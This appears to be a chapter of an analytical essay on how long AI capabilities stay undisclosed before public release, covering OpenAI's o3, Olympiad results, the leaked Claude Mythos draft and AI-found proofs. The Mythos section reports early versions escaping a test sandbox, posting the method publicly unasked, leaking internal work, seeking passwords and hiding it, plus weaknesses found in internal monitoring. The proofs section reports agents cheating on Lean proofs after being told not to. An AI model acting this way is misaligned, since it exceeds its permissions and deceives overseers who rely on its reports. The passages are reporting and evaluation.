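OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, at the last of 12 daily product events. The Information had reported the day before that the model was coming. Willison's *Live blog* (2024) records his disappointment that the event's title, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", suggested he would not get a model to try. Altman said OpenAI planned to launch a smaller version, o3-mini, around the end of January and o3 shortly afterwards.

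Safety researchers had until 10 January to apply to OpenAI for early access. In its call for applicants, *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited them to build new tests or demonstrate how reasoning models could cause serious harm. The company said this would add to its usual testing, which involved outside specialists and the American and British AI safety institutes.

o3's result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, attracted the most attention. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. The model scored 75.7 per cent at one level of computing power and 87.5 per cent at a much higher one, compared with 32 per cent for o1 at its highest setting.

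ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) says that the organization tested these two levels "at OpenAI's direction". o3 made six attempts at each puzzle at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher level. Dividing the published token counts by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both levels. The extra 12 points therefore came from making about 170 times as many attempts and choosing among the answers, rather than from longer reasoning on each attempt. ARC Prize now estimates that the higher level cost $4,560 per puzzle, whereas paying a person to solve one would cost about $5.

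OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75 per cent of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for training. This was allowed, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training helped. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, still considered the result a breakthrough, but said o3 was not AGI because it failed some very easy puzzles even with the larger budget.

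The FrontierMath result was harder for outsiders to assess. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25.2 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. OpenAI's funding of the problems became public the same day. Epoch AI later acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the solutions, except those for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

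None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the company's figure was accurate but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it ran its own test on the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. A secret test is useful mainly because the developer cannot prepare for it, and OpenAI had most of the answers.

### The o3 that customers received

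OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 to paying ChatGPT users and to developers. The table compares the released model with o1 and with the o3 announced in December 2024. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* lists most of the announced scores. Beebom and 42neurons give OpenAI's figures for the released version in the table's top three rows.

| Test | o1 | o3 as announced | o3 as released |
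|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 78.0% | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 48.9% | 71.7% | 69.1% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1891 | 2727 | 2706 |
| FrontierMath | About 2% or less | 25.2% | About 10%, in Epoch's test |
| ARC-AGI-1, unpublished puzzles | 25 to 32% | 75.7 to 87.5% | 41 to 53% |

The two versions of o3 were almost equal at programming. Codeforces ratings work much like the Arena's, so a 21-point difference means the December model would beat the released one about 53 per cent of the time. Either would beat o1 about 99 per cent of the time. The SWE-bench scores were also close, though OpenAI (2025) says its April tests left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they would not run on its systems.

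The drop on science questions may be partly due to how OpenAI scored the answers. At the December event, OpenAI gave o1's score on the AIME mathematics exam as 83.3 per cent. It had earlier reported that figure for taking the most common of 64 answers, not for a single attempt. If OpenAI also used this method for o3's December scores in mathematics and science, they would naturally be higher than the single-attempt scores in April.

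The large drops are in FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1. Epoch published a FrontierMath result of about 10 per cent two days after the release. According to a TechCrunch article reposted by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, although people remembered the headline score. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got the higher score by giving the model more computing power or better supporting software, or by running it on a different set of problems, 180 instead of Epoch's 290.

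OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December version. It could interpret images, which the December version could not. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products and had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles. The company also offered customers less computing power per question than the December version had used. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41 per cent on the puzzles at the low setting and 53 per cent at the medium one. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology.

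Because all these things changed together, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. Computing power was probably important, since even the lower December setting allowed six attempts per puzzle. The released o3 was clearly better than o1, and OpenAI had said the December results came from "an early version". But the announcement encouraged people to expect a score of 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI has never sold the version that achieved it.

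### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours. OpenAI said its model worked under the same time limits, without the internet or other tools. It solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*, 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold.

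The problems were only days old, so the model could not have learned the solutions in training. OpenAI said it had used general advances in reinforcement learning and in computing at answer time, the approach behind o1, rather than building the model specially for mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) noted that the released models o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 all fell short of a bronze medal in separate tests on the same problems.

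OpenAI had three former Olympiad medallists mark each proof independently and then agree on the score. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that only the organisers' marking guidelines, which outsiders did not have, could justify a claim to a medal. He worked for a competitor, but the objection was reasonable because OpenAI's score of 35 was exactly the gold threshold that year, and losing a single point would have meant silver. OpenAI published the proofs, so other mathematicians could at least check them.

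Google DeepMind announced its result two days later. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, had solved the same five problems for the same score. This time the Olympiad's own graders had marked the solutions, and the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points in a statement quoted in TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad*. Google's system had scored 28 the year before, after people translated the problems into a formal mathematical language. Deep Think worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

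The two companies also disagreed about when they should have announced their results. The organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025). OpenAI's Noam Brown said an organiser had asked the company to wait only until the closing ceremony was over. Google's Demis Hassabis said his team had waited until it had permission.

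Their plans for release differed more. Wei said OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months, and Altman said "many months". Both said GPT-5 was coming soon, and Altman warned people not to expect the Olympiad model's ability from it. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog inferred that GPT-5 might be significantly behind what OpenAI had internally. GPT-5 came out on 7 August. Altman had said only that future models would use the new techniques, and OpenAI did not name the product that would use them, so the ability has no clear release date.

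Google took less than two weeks to narrow the gap between its public and internal models, offering subscribers a version of Deep Think on 1 August. This version was faster but reached only bronze standard on the same problems in Google's own tests. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians. In September, when Google reported another gold-level result at a university programming contest, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) still described the subscribers' version as "lightweight".

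### Days instead of months

In April 2025, less than a week before o3's release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Eight people who worked at the company or tested its models from outside told the newspaper that they now had days, sometimes less than a week, for evaluations that had once taken months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. They also said that the tests had become less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing risks, according to the Investing.com summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

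OpenAI gave a different account when it released o3, saying that o3 and o4-mini had been through its "most rigorous safety program to date" and that both were below its threshold for high risk in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The two accounts could both be true. OpenAI could have run more tests than before in less time, partly with automated tools, and some researchers may have had an early o3 for weeks. But o3 changed between December and April, and testing an early version for months is a poor substitute for testing the final one. The evaluators of GPT-4 had run into the same problem two years earlier.

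Competition may have shortened release delays. GPT-4 came out at least 195 days after its pretraining ended, and o3 came out 117 days after its announcement, though these delays are counted from different starting points. By the time o3 was released, several companies had reasoning models, including Google and China's DeepSeek. In February 2025 Altman had indicated that OpenAI would put o3's technology into a later system instead of releasing o3 in ChatGPT. Pressure from competitors seems to have changed his mind, and without that reversal o3's delay would have been longer.

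OpenAI has not said when o3's pretraining ended, which weakens the comparison with GPT-4. OpenAI also had two more years of experience in turning models into products, so o3 may not have needed some of the work that made GPT-4 usable. OpenAI was prepared to hold back the Olympiad model for many months, even though a close competitor had the same score. Competition probably hurried o3 and its testing, but these cases do not show a general trend towards shorter delays.

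Competition more clearly encouraged early announcements. A company can claim the lead with a preview months before it has a product that is safe, cheap and reliable enough to sell. It can also show investors and potential recruits that it is still making progress. As a result, the public learns about a capability soon after the company develops it, even when the release comes much later.

### Who chooses the test

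Developers decide which results to announce, so a company can publish a model's high score on one test and omit its low score on another. They also choose the date. OpenAI announced its Olympiad result two days before Google announced an equal one, which gave OpenAI much of the publicity. For o3, OpenAI also chose the computing budget. ARC Prize published the cost and number of attempts behind o3's 87.5 per cent, which made that score much easier to interpret than the one on FrontierMath.

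When a company announces a result before releasing the model, outsiders cannot repeat the test. Mathematicians could check OpenAI's Olympiad proofs line by line, but they could not tell how many failed attempts the company had discarded or whether the model would do as well on a different exam.

Anonymous trials avoid some of these problems because the public asks the questions. But a developer can enter several variants of a model and publicise only the best. If ten variants are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high. In 2025 academic and industry researchers accused the Arena of letting a few large companies benefit in this way. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site, by then called LMArena, replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and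 that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the statistical objection, because picking the highest of several ratings tends to overstate a model's quality even if every developer can do it.

The tested model may also differ from the one customers get. Meta acknowledged in 2025 that it had promoted scores from a version of a model different from the one it gave developers. Arena's rules of April 2026 require a developer to confirm in writing that the version tested before release is identical to the one it intends to publish. If the versions differ, the site removes the score until it can test the public one. Under a similar rule, o3's December 2024 score on ARC-AGI-1 would have been removed after the model's release in April 2025.

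### The dates for o3 and the Olympiad model

The earliest evidence of o3's abilities comes from its tests. Epoch thought that OpenAI had probably used a set of FrontierMath problems dated 26 November 2024, so that test would have taken place between then and the announcement 24 days later. Contestants sat the Olympiad papers on 15 and 16 July 2025, so OpenAI's model must have solved the problems between then and 19 July.

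These dates show only when OpenAI ran a particular test, and both models may have been capable of similar work weeks or months earlier. The release delay for o3 also depends on treating the December and April versions as the same model. If they count as different models, the public has never had access to the one OpenAI announced in December.

| Date or interval | o3 | OpenAI's Olympiad model |
|---|---|---|
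| Existence date | Probably between 26 November and 20 December 2024 | Between 15 and 19 July 2025 |
| Report date | 20 December 2024 | 19 July 2025 |
| Confirmation date | 20 December 2024 | 19 July 2025 |
| Public access date | 16 April 2025, in a different version | Not established |
| Undisclosed period | Up to 24 days from the first known test | Up to 4 days from the test |
| Release delay | 117 to 141 days | Unknown; OpenAI expected "many months" |

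## The accidental disclosure of Claude Mythos, 2026

The public learned of Claude Mythos because Anthropic left a draft announcement of the model publicly accessible. Fortune reported on the draft on 26 March 2026, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was testing the model. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for 30 days. On 7 April Anthropic announced a limited release under the name Claude Mythos Preview, and on 9 June it released a newer model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public.

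This leak was much easier to check than the Q* reports because it came from Anthropic's own text, and the company did not deny that the text was genuine.

### The first month inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview dates the first widespread internal use to 24 February. Early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable, which worried Anthropic enough to hold a 24-hour review before staff could use it with their coding tools. It had not done this for any earlier model. A small group ran about a dozen sets of tests. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and pressed it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The model refused, and the group found no sign of consistent hidden goals.

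The review delayed staff use by a day, but Anthropic continued training the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that, after seeing how early versions behaved in real work, the company added exercises that penalised the model for giving itself extra permissions, taking destructive shortcuts and doing more than the user had asked. The training pauses reported in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) came months later, after incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, and did not affect the release of Mythos Preview.

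Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions of Mythos. Some were leaks. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape a closed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. The model gained internet access and emailed the researcher, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Another early version put internal technical work on a public web page against the user's wishes. Such posts could have revealed an unreleased model to anyone who found them, though no outsider is known to have learned of Mythos this way.

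### Files that were public by default

Anthropic ran its website with a content management system, software that stores a site's pages, pictures and documents. The system gave each uploaded file a public web address unless someone marked the file as private. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that people with some technical knowledge could also query the system for a list of its files without logging in. A draft that did not appear on the website could therefore still be open to anyone who queried the system.

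Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, located the documents separately. Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic’s step change Mythos model* credits both with discovering the store, and Fortune says it asked Pauwels to assess the material. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 unpublished items, most of them unused banners, logos and other pictures. One image had a title about an employee's parental leave, and another item described a private retreat for the heads of large European companies.

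Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on Thursday 26 March. Anthropic closed the data store to public searches, and the magazine published its story that evening. The company blamed human error in setting up the system and said its AI tools had played no part. It also said the files did not involve customer data or its AI systems. The leak did not give anyone access to Mythos, and it would have been far more serious if it had exposed the model's weights.

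*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the draft used two names. Mythos apparently referred to the model and Capybara to a new tier above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest and most expensive tier. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training Mythos, but a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was still "developing" it. The draft had headings and a publication date, so it may have described Mythos as it would be on launch day.

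### Who already knew

Anthropic told Fortune that a small group of early-access customers was already testing the model. These customers probably included some of the large companies that Anthropic named on 7 April as the first partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws. The 11 partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Google, which builds competing models. Anthropic said that day that many partners had been using Mythos Preview for "several weeks". The leak had happened only 12 days earlier, so those partners must have had access before the public knew the model existed.

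Outside evaluators also knew about the model before its release. METR and Epoch AI tested it, as did unnamed government organisations, which looked at risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, examined an early version. A METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's system for monitoring its models' behaviour inside the company, and found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic.

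These evaluators can improve what the public eventually learns because they can contradict the developer, but they did little to shorten the secrecy around Mythos. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and published its estimate in May, after Anthropic had announced the model. Developers presumably expect discretion from outsiders who get early access, and an evaluator that broke an embargo might not get the next model.

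Anthropic also planned to let the European chief executives try unreleased abilities at a country-house hotel in England, according to the leaked retreat document. If the retreat had taken place first, the executives would have seen these abilities before regulators in many of their own countries had heard of them.

The partners' early access has led to a dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks whenever it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April. The essay *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that giving the first partners access was probably a public deployment,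 which would make the discussion weeks late.

The policy did not define public deployment. A confidential trial with a few customers is arguably private, but the April release was also restricted, and Anthropic seems to have treated that release as public. The essay is more tentative about the 30-day rule, because the policy did not specify when Anthropic had to make its determination. If the 30 days had started with the first internal use, they would have ended on 26 March, the day of Fortune's report.

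### What the draft claimed and what testers found

In the passages that Fortune quoted, Anthropic gave no test scores. It claimed that Mythos had "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model, on coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and that Mythos was far ahead of every other model in cyber ability. The first three results in the table are Anthropic's own, and the fourth comes from an outside tester that Anthropic does not name.

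| Claim in the draft | Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better at coding | Writing a compiler: share of complex tests passed | 77.2% | Opus 4.6: 65.8% |
| Much better at academic reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, very hard expert questions, with tools | 64.7% | Opus 4.6: 53.1% |
| Much better at cybersecurity | CyberGym: reproducing known flaws in real software | 83% | Opus 4.6: 67% |
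| Far ahead of all other models in cyber ability | Simulated attack on a company network | Completed | No earlier frontier model had completed it |

These are large improvements, though "dramatically" is too strong a word for a gain of about 12 percentage points. The cyber result is more impressive than it first looks, because Mythos Preview failed about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's Firefox test shows the difference more clearly. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes from an old version of the browser and asked it to turn one into an attack that ran the attacker's code. The model had to judge which flaws were worth pursuing as well as exploit them. Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, and could use only one flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, usually by picking the same two flaws, and could use four in all. The test left out the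 browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally confines such attacks, so these were not complete attacks on a user's computer.

The outside tester estimated that the company-network attack would take an expert more than ten hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, which supports the draft's claim of a lead. But the simulated company had no active defences and only weak monitoring. The same tester reported that the model could not complete an attack on a simulated industrial system or find a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox. The model's results were still improving when it reached the tester's limit on how much text it could process, so they are a lower bound on its abilities.

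The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own network-attack test. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version finished 6 of 10 in May. Both versions could sometimes complete the attack, but with so few attempts, luck could explain the difference between them. If the versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of those successes by chance about 18 per cent of the time.

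METR measured a broader ability by estimating the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the model could do substantial work, but it does not reliably show how far ahead the model was. It also does not mean that the model worked unaided for 16 hours, or that it could safely be left to do so.

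Anthropic's spokesperson had called the model "a step change", and the company tested this idea by combining hundreds of benchmarks into one score and plotting its best models' scores over time. It fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, indicating faster progress, depending on where the company divided the series. Anthropic stresses that the uncertainty is large, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

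The company attributes the acceleration to advances by human researchers, not to help from earlier models. It interviewed the people involved but has not published the details, so outsiders have little way to check this.

Staff enthusiasm was a less reliable guide to what the model could do. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic heard several claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. It followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what had been described. In some cases the model had carried out a person's idea well. If an employee had passed these claims to a reporter in early March, the first public account of Mythos would probably have been more exciting and less accurate than the leaked draft. The sources for the Q* stories may have made similar mistakes.

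### Whether the leak changed the release

Shares in cybersecurity companies fell after the report. Investors may have worried that a model able to find and fix flaws would replace some of the industry's products, or that attackers would overwhelm those products. The fall shows that investors took the claims seriously, but it is not evidence that the claims were true. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both cybersecurity companies, were among the first Glasswing partners. If they were also among the early users, some of their staff knew more about the model than their shareholders did.

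The leak does not seem to have changed Anthropic's basic plan. The draft already proposed starting with a small group and giving organisations that defend software a head start over attackers, which Glasswing did 12 days after the leak. Anthropic could hardly have recruited 11 large partners and more than 40 other organisations in that time without earlier preparation, and many of the partners were already using the model.

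Some details changed between the draft and the announcement. Anthropic dropped the Capybara name and called the model a preview. The draft had described Mythos as not yet ready for general release, whereas in April the company said it had decided against making the model generally available. It might have reached this firmer position without the leak, since its staff were still discovering what the model could do. The leak may also have hurried the launch. Fortune did not report the draft's publication date, which would help settle whether it did.

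The main effect of the disclosure was that the public learned of the model 12 days early, assuming Anthropic would still have launched on 7 April. People also saw the company's warning about cyberattacks before it had named any partners or explained its precautions.

### Why Anthropic limited access

Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write programs to exploit them, with little human help. Anthropic restricted early access mainly because this skill is useful to both defenders and attackers. It argued that giving the model first to organisations that maintain important software would let them repair flaws before criminals had a similar tool.

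The company also lacked suitable safeguards for a general release. It had built programs to detect three kinds of request: clearly harmful ones such as writing a computer worm, risky ones such as developing an exploit, and common ones such as looking for flaws. It only monitored these requests from the Glasswing partners, because blocking them would have prevented much of the defensive work. It planned to block the clearly harmful requests and most of the risky ones for the public.

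Anthropic may also have kept the number of users small for commercial reasons, since the leaked draft described the model as expensive to run. Anthropic acknowledged that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The later release of Fable 5 is evidence that the security concern was sincere, because Anthropic continued to withhold the cyber abilities when it was ready to sell the rest. Cost could still have been a reason for the delay before June.

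One objection to limited access is that it favours the organisations on the list. A small software company outside Glasswing had to wait, even if its products had many flaws that Mythos Preview could have found. The partners maintain software that much of the world uses, so their repairs protect many people who never use the model. But they cannot repair everything, and a competitor's model or a stolen copy of Mythos Preview could let attackers find such flaws before other organisations are ready.

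Another objection is that the model might act against its users' wishes. The essay on the missing risk discussion describes the potential damage from the first partners' systems as "approximately 'the whole internet'", and calls those partners close to the worst possible recipients of such a model. Early versions had searched for passwords they were not supposed to have and, in rare cases, tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic asked its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do lasting harm, and it reports that small outside trials produced no serious incidents. The trials offer some reassurance, but small trials are unlikely to reveal rare failures, and Anthropic's own 24-hour review had missed the worst ones.

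Because access was limited, independent researchers also could not repeat Anthropic's tests, as with the version of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024. On balance, it was still reasonable to restrict the cyber abilities, because outside testers confirmed a real advance and the safeguards for public use were not ready. The case for withholding the model's ordinary coding and reasoning abilities was weaker, and was based on how hard they were to separate from its ability to attack software.

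### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic continued to release weaker models in the meantime. It acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, that the new model did not advance beyond its most capable one.

Twelve days later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has added safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners, beginning with those in Glasswing. Mythos 5 was later involved in security incidents of its own.

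Neither is the model that Fortune revealed in March. If public access means access to that exact model, the June release does not count. But people outside Anthropic wanted to know what the model could do, and Fable 5 gave them general coding and reasoning of the same class, though not the cyber ability that had caused most of the alarm. In June, a programmer could use Fable 5 to write a large application, but a security researcher outside the partner group still could not use it to develop an exploit.

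The two abilities therefore need separate public access dates. Both are counted as existing from 24 February, when widespread staff use began. Anthropic had seen signs of the model's strength before then, so the intervals between existence and public access are minimums.

| Date or interval | Mythos: general coding and reasoning | Mythos: advanced cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| Existence date | By 24 February 2026 | By 24 February 2026 |
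| Report date | 26 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 |
| Confirmation date | 26 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 |
| Limited release announced | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Public access date | 9 June 2026, through Fable 5 | None through Fable 5; partners only |
| Undisclosed period | At least 30 days | At least 30 days |
| Release delay | At least 105 days | More than 105 days |

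## Mathematical proofs from unreleased models, May to November 2026

Between May and November 2026, AI models found or helped find proofs that settled several long-standing mathematical problems. OpenAI published most of these proofs, using models that were unavailable to the public. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the most famous one, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the results concern Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

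A proof is unusually good evidence of a hidden capability because outsiders can check it without access to the model. Outsiders could also check the Olympiad proofs of 2025, but the people who set those problems already had solutions. If a model solves a problem that is still open, it cannot have copied the answer from its training data.

Someone has to confirm that the problem is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, had not known about those papers.

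Even when a proof is correct, outsiders still depend on the developer to tell them which model produced it, how much people helped and how many other attempts failed.

### What Lean can and cannot confirm

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check each step. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

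The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but it cannot check whether that theorem is the famous problem. For example, the Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for some numbers *s* is the infinite sum 1/1^*s* + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* and so on. For the numbers that matter to the hypothesis, this sum does not settle on a value, and mathematicians extend the function to them by other means. Mathlib assigns the value zero to any sum that does not settle. If an author carelessly defined the function by the sum alone, it would have zeros where the hypothesis says there are none, and Lean would accept a short "disproof" of the hypothesis.

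A trusted statement written in advance reduces this danger. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the zeta function to Mathlib, including a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. When a proof arrived a year later, checkers could compare its theorem with that statement, which people had written for other purposes.

An author can also assume most of what needs to be proved. In the Lean community's Zulip chat archive, users mention altered statements and extra axioms as faults to look for in claimed proofs. AI models may introduce such faults deliberately. The Next Web cites a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents and 71 conjectures written in Lean, in which 14 per cent cheated after being told not to.

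Lean itself can have bugs. Earlier in 2026, a bug caused it to accept a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean rejected the disproof once programmers had fixed the bug. Checking a proof with several independently written programs makes such errors much less likely.

### The unit-distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Suppose someone places *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. The best arrangement known before 2026 was a rescaled grid, which gives about this many:

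n^(1 + C/log log n)

Here *C* is a constant. Because log log *n* grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that this would happen with every arrangement. OpenAI's model showed that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least this many pairs:

n^(1 + δ)

The number *δ* is fixed and greater than zero, so the exponent stays above 1. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, showed that *δ* can be 0.014. The improvement in the exponent is small, but for large enough *n* it beats the old grid by any given factor. The proof uses algebraic number theory, which specialists had not expected to help with a question about points and distances.

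OpenAI did not name the model but described it as a new general-purpose reasoning model without special training in mathematics. Staff gave it a collection of Erdős problems as part of a wider evaluation and did not target this problem. OpenAI says the model found the proof autonomously. The company then measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power, which helps to show whether the first success was luck.

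Of the four disclosures, this one is the easiest to accept, because outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the result a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). Bloom gave only "a moderated yes" when he asked himself whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem.

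### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. They treat a fluid as continuous instead of tracking its molecules, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast weather. The Millennium problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing it properly.

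On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that blowup, in which a fluid's speed becomes infinite, can occur. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, becomes longer and thinner, and spins faster, while its total energy stays finite. The difficulty is keeping the force smooth as the speed becomes infinite, which requires very large terms in the equations to cancel almost exactly.

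The Clay Institute's formulation of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them is enough to solve it. Proving A or B would establish that smooth solutions always exist without an outside force. Proving C or D would establish that solutions can break down when a smooth outside force acts. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. The proof does not settle whether solutions can break down without an outside force.

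OpenAI says it had been training the model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they gave the model all the open ones and some easier questions. They ran many copies of it as cooperating agents that could exchange messages within a group, run code and read a stored version of the internet.

One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a flow. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup without an outside force in about 50 hours, which surprised OpenAI's staff. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When a further-trained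 version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. People had a substantial role in choosing the problem, moving resources and passing on ideas, though OpenAI attributes the mathematics to the agents.

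Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives told reporters the work cost "millions of dollars". The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems. Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. The internal model's actual running cost may be quite different.

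Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. They had not yet worked through the whole 166-page argument, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

OpenAI published the proof 11 days after it began training the model on 28 August. The first prompts came four days into that training, and pretraining usually takes much longer than four days; even LaMDA's took almost two months. OpenAI therefore probably started with a model that was already capable and trained it further, so some of what the model could do probably predates those 11 days. OpenAI has not said which model it started with or how long that model had existed.

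### Buckmaster's account and OpenAI's

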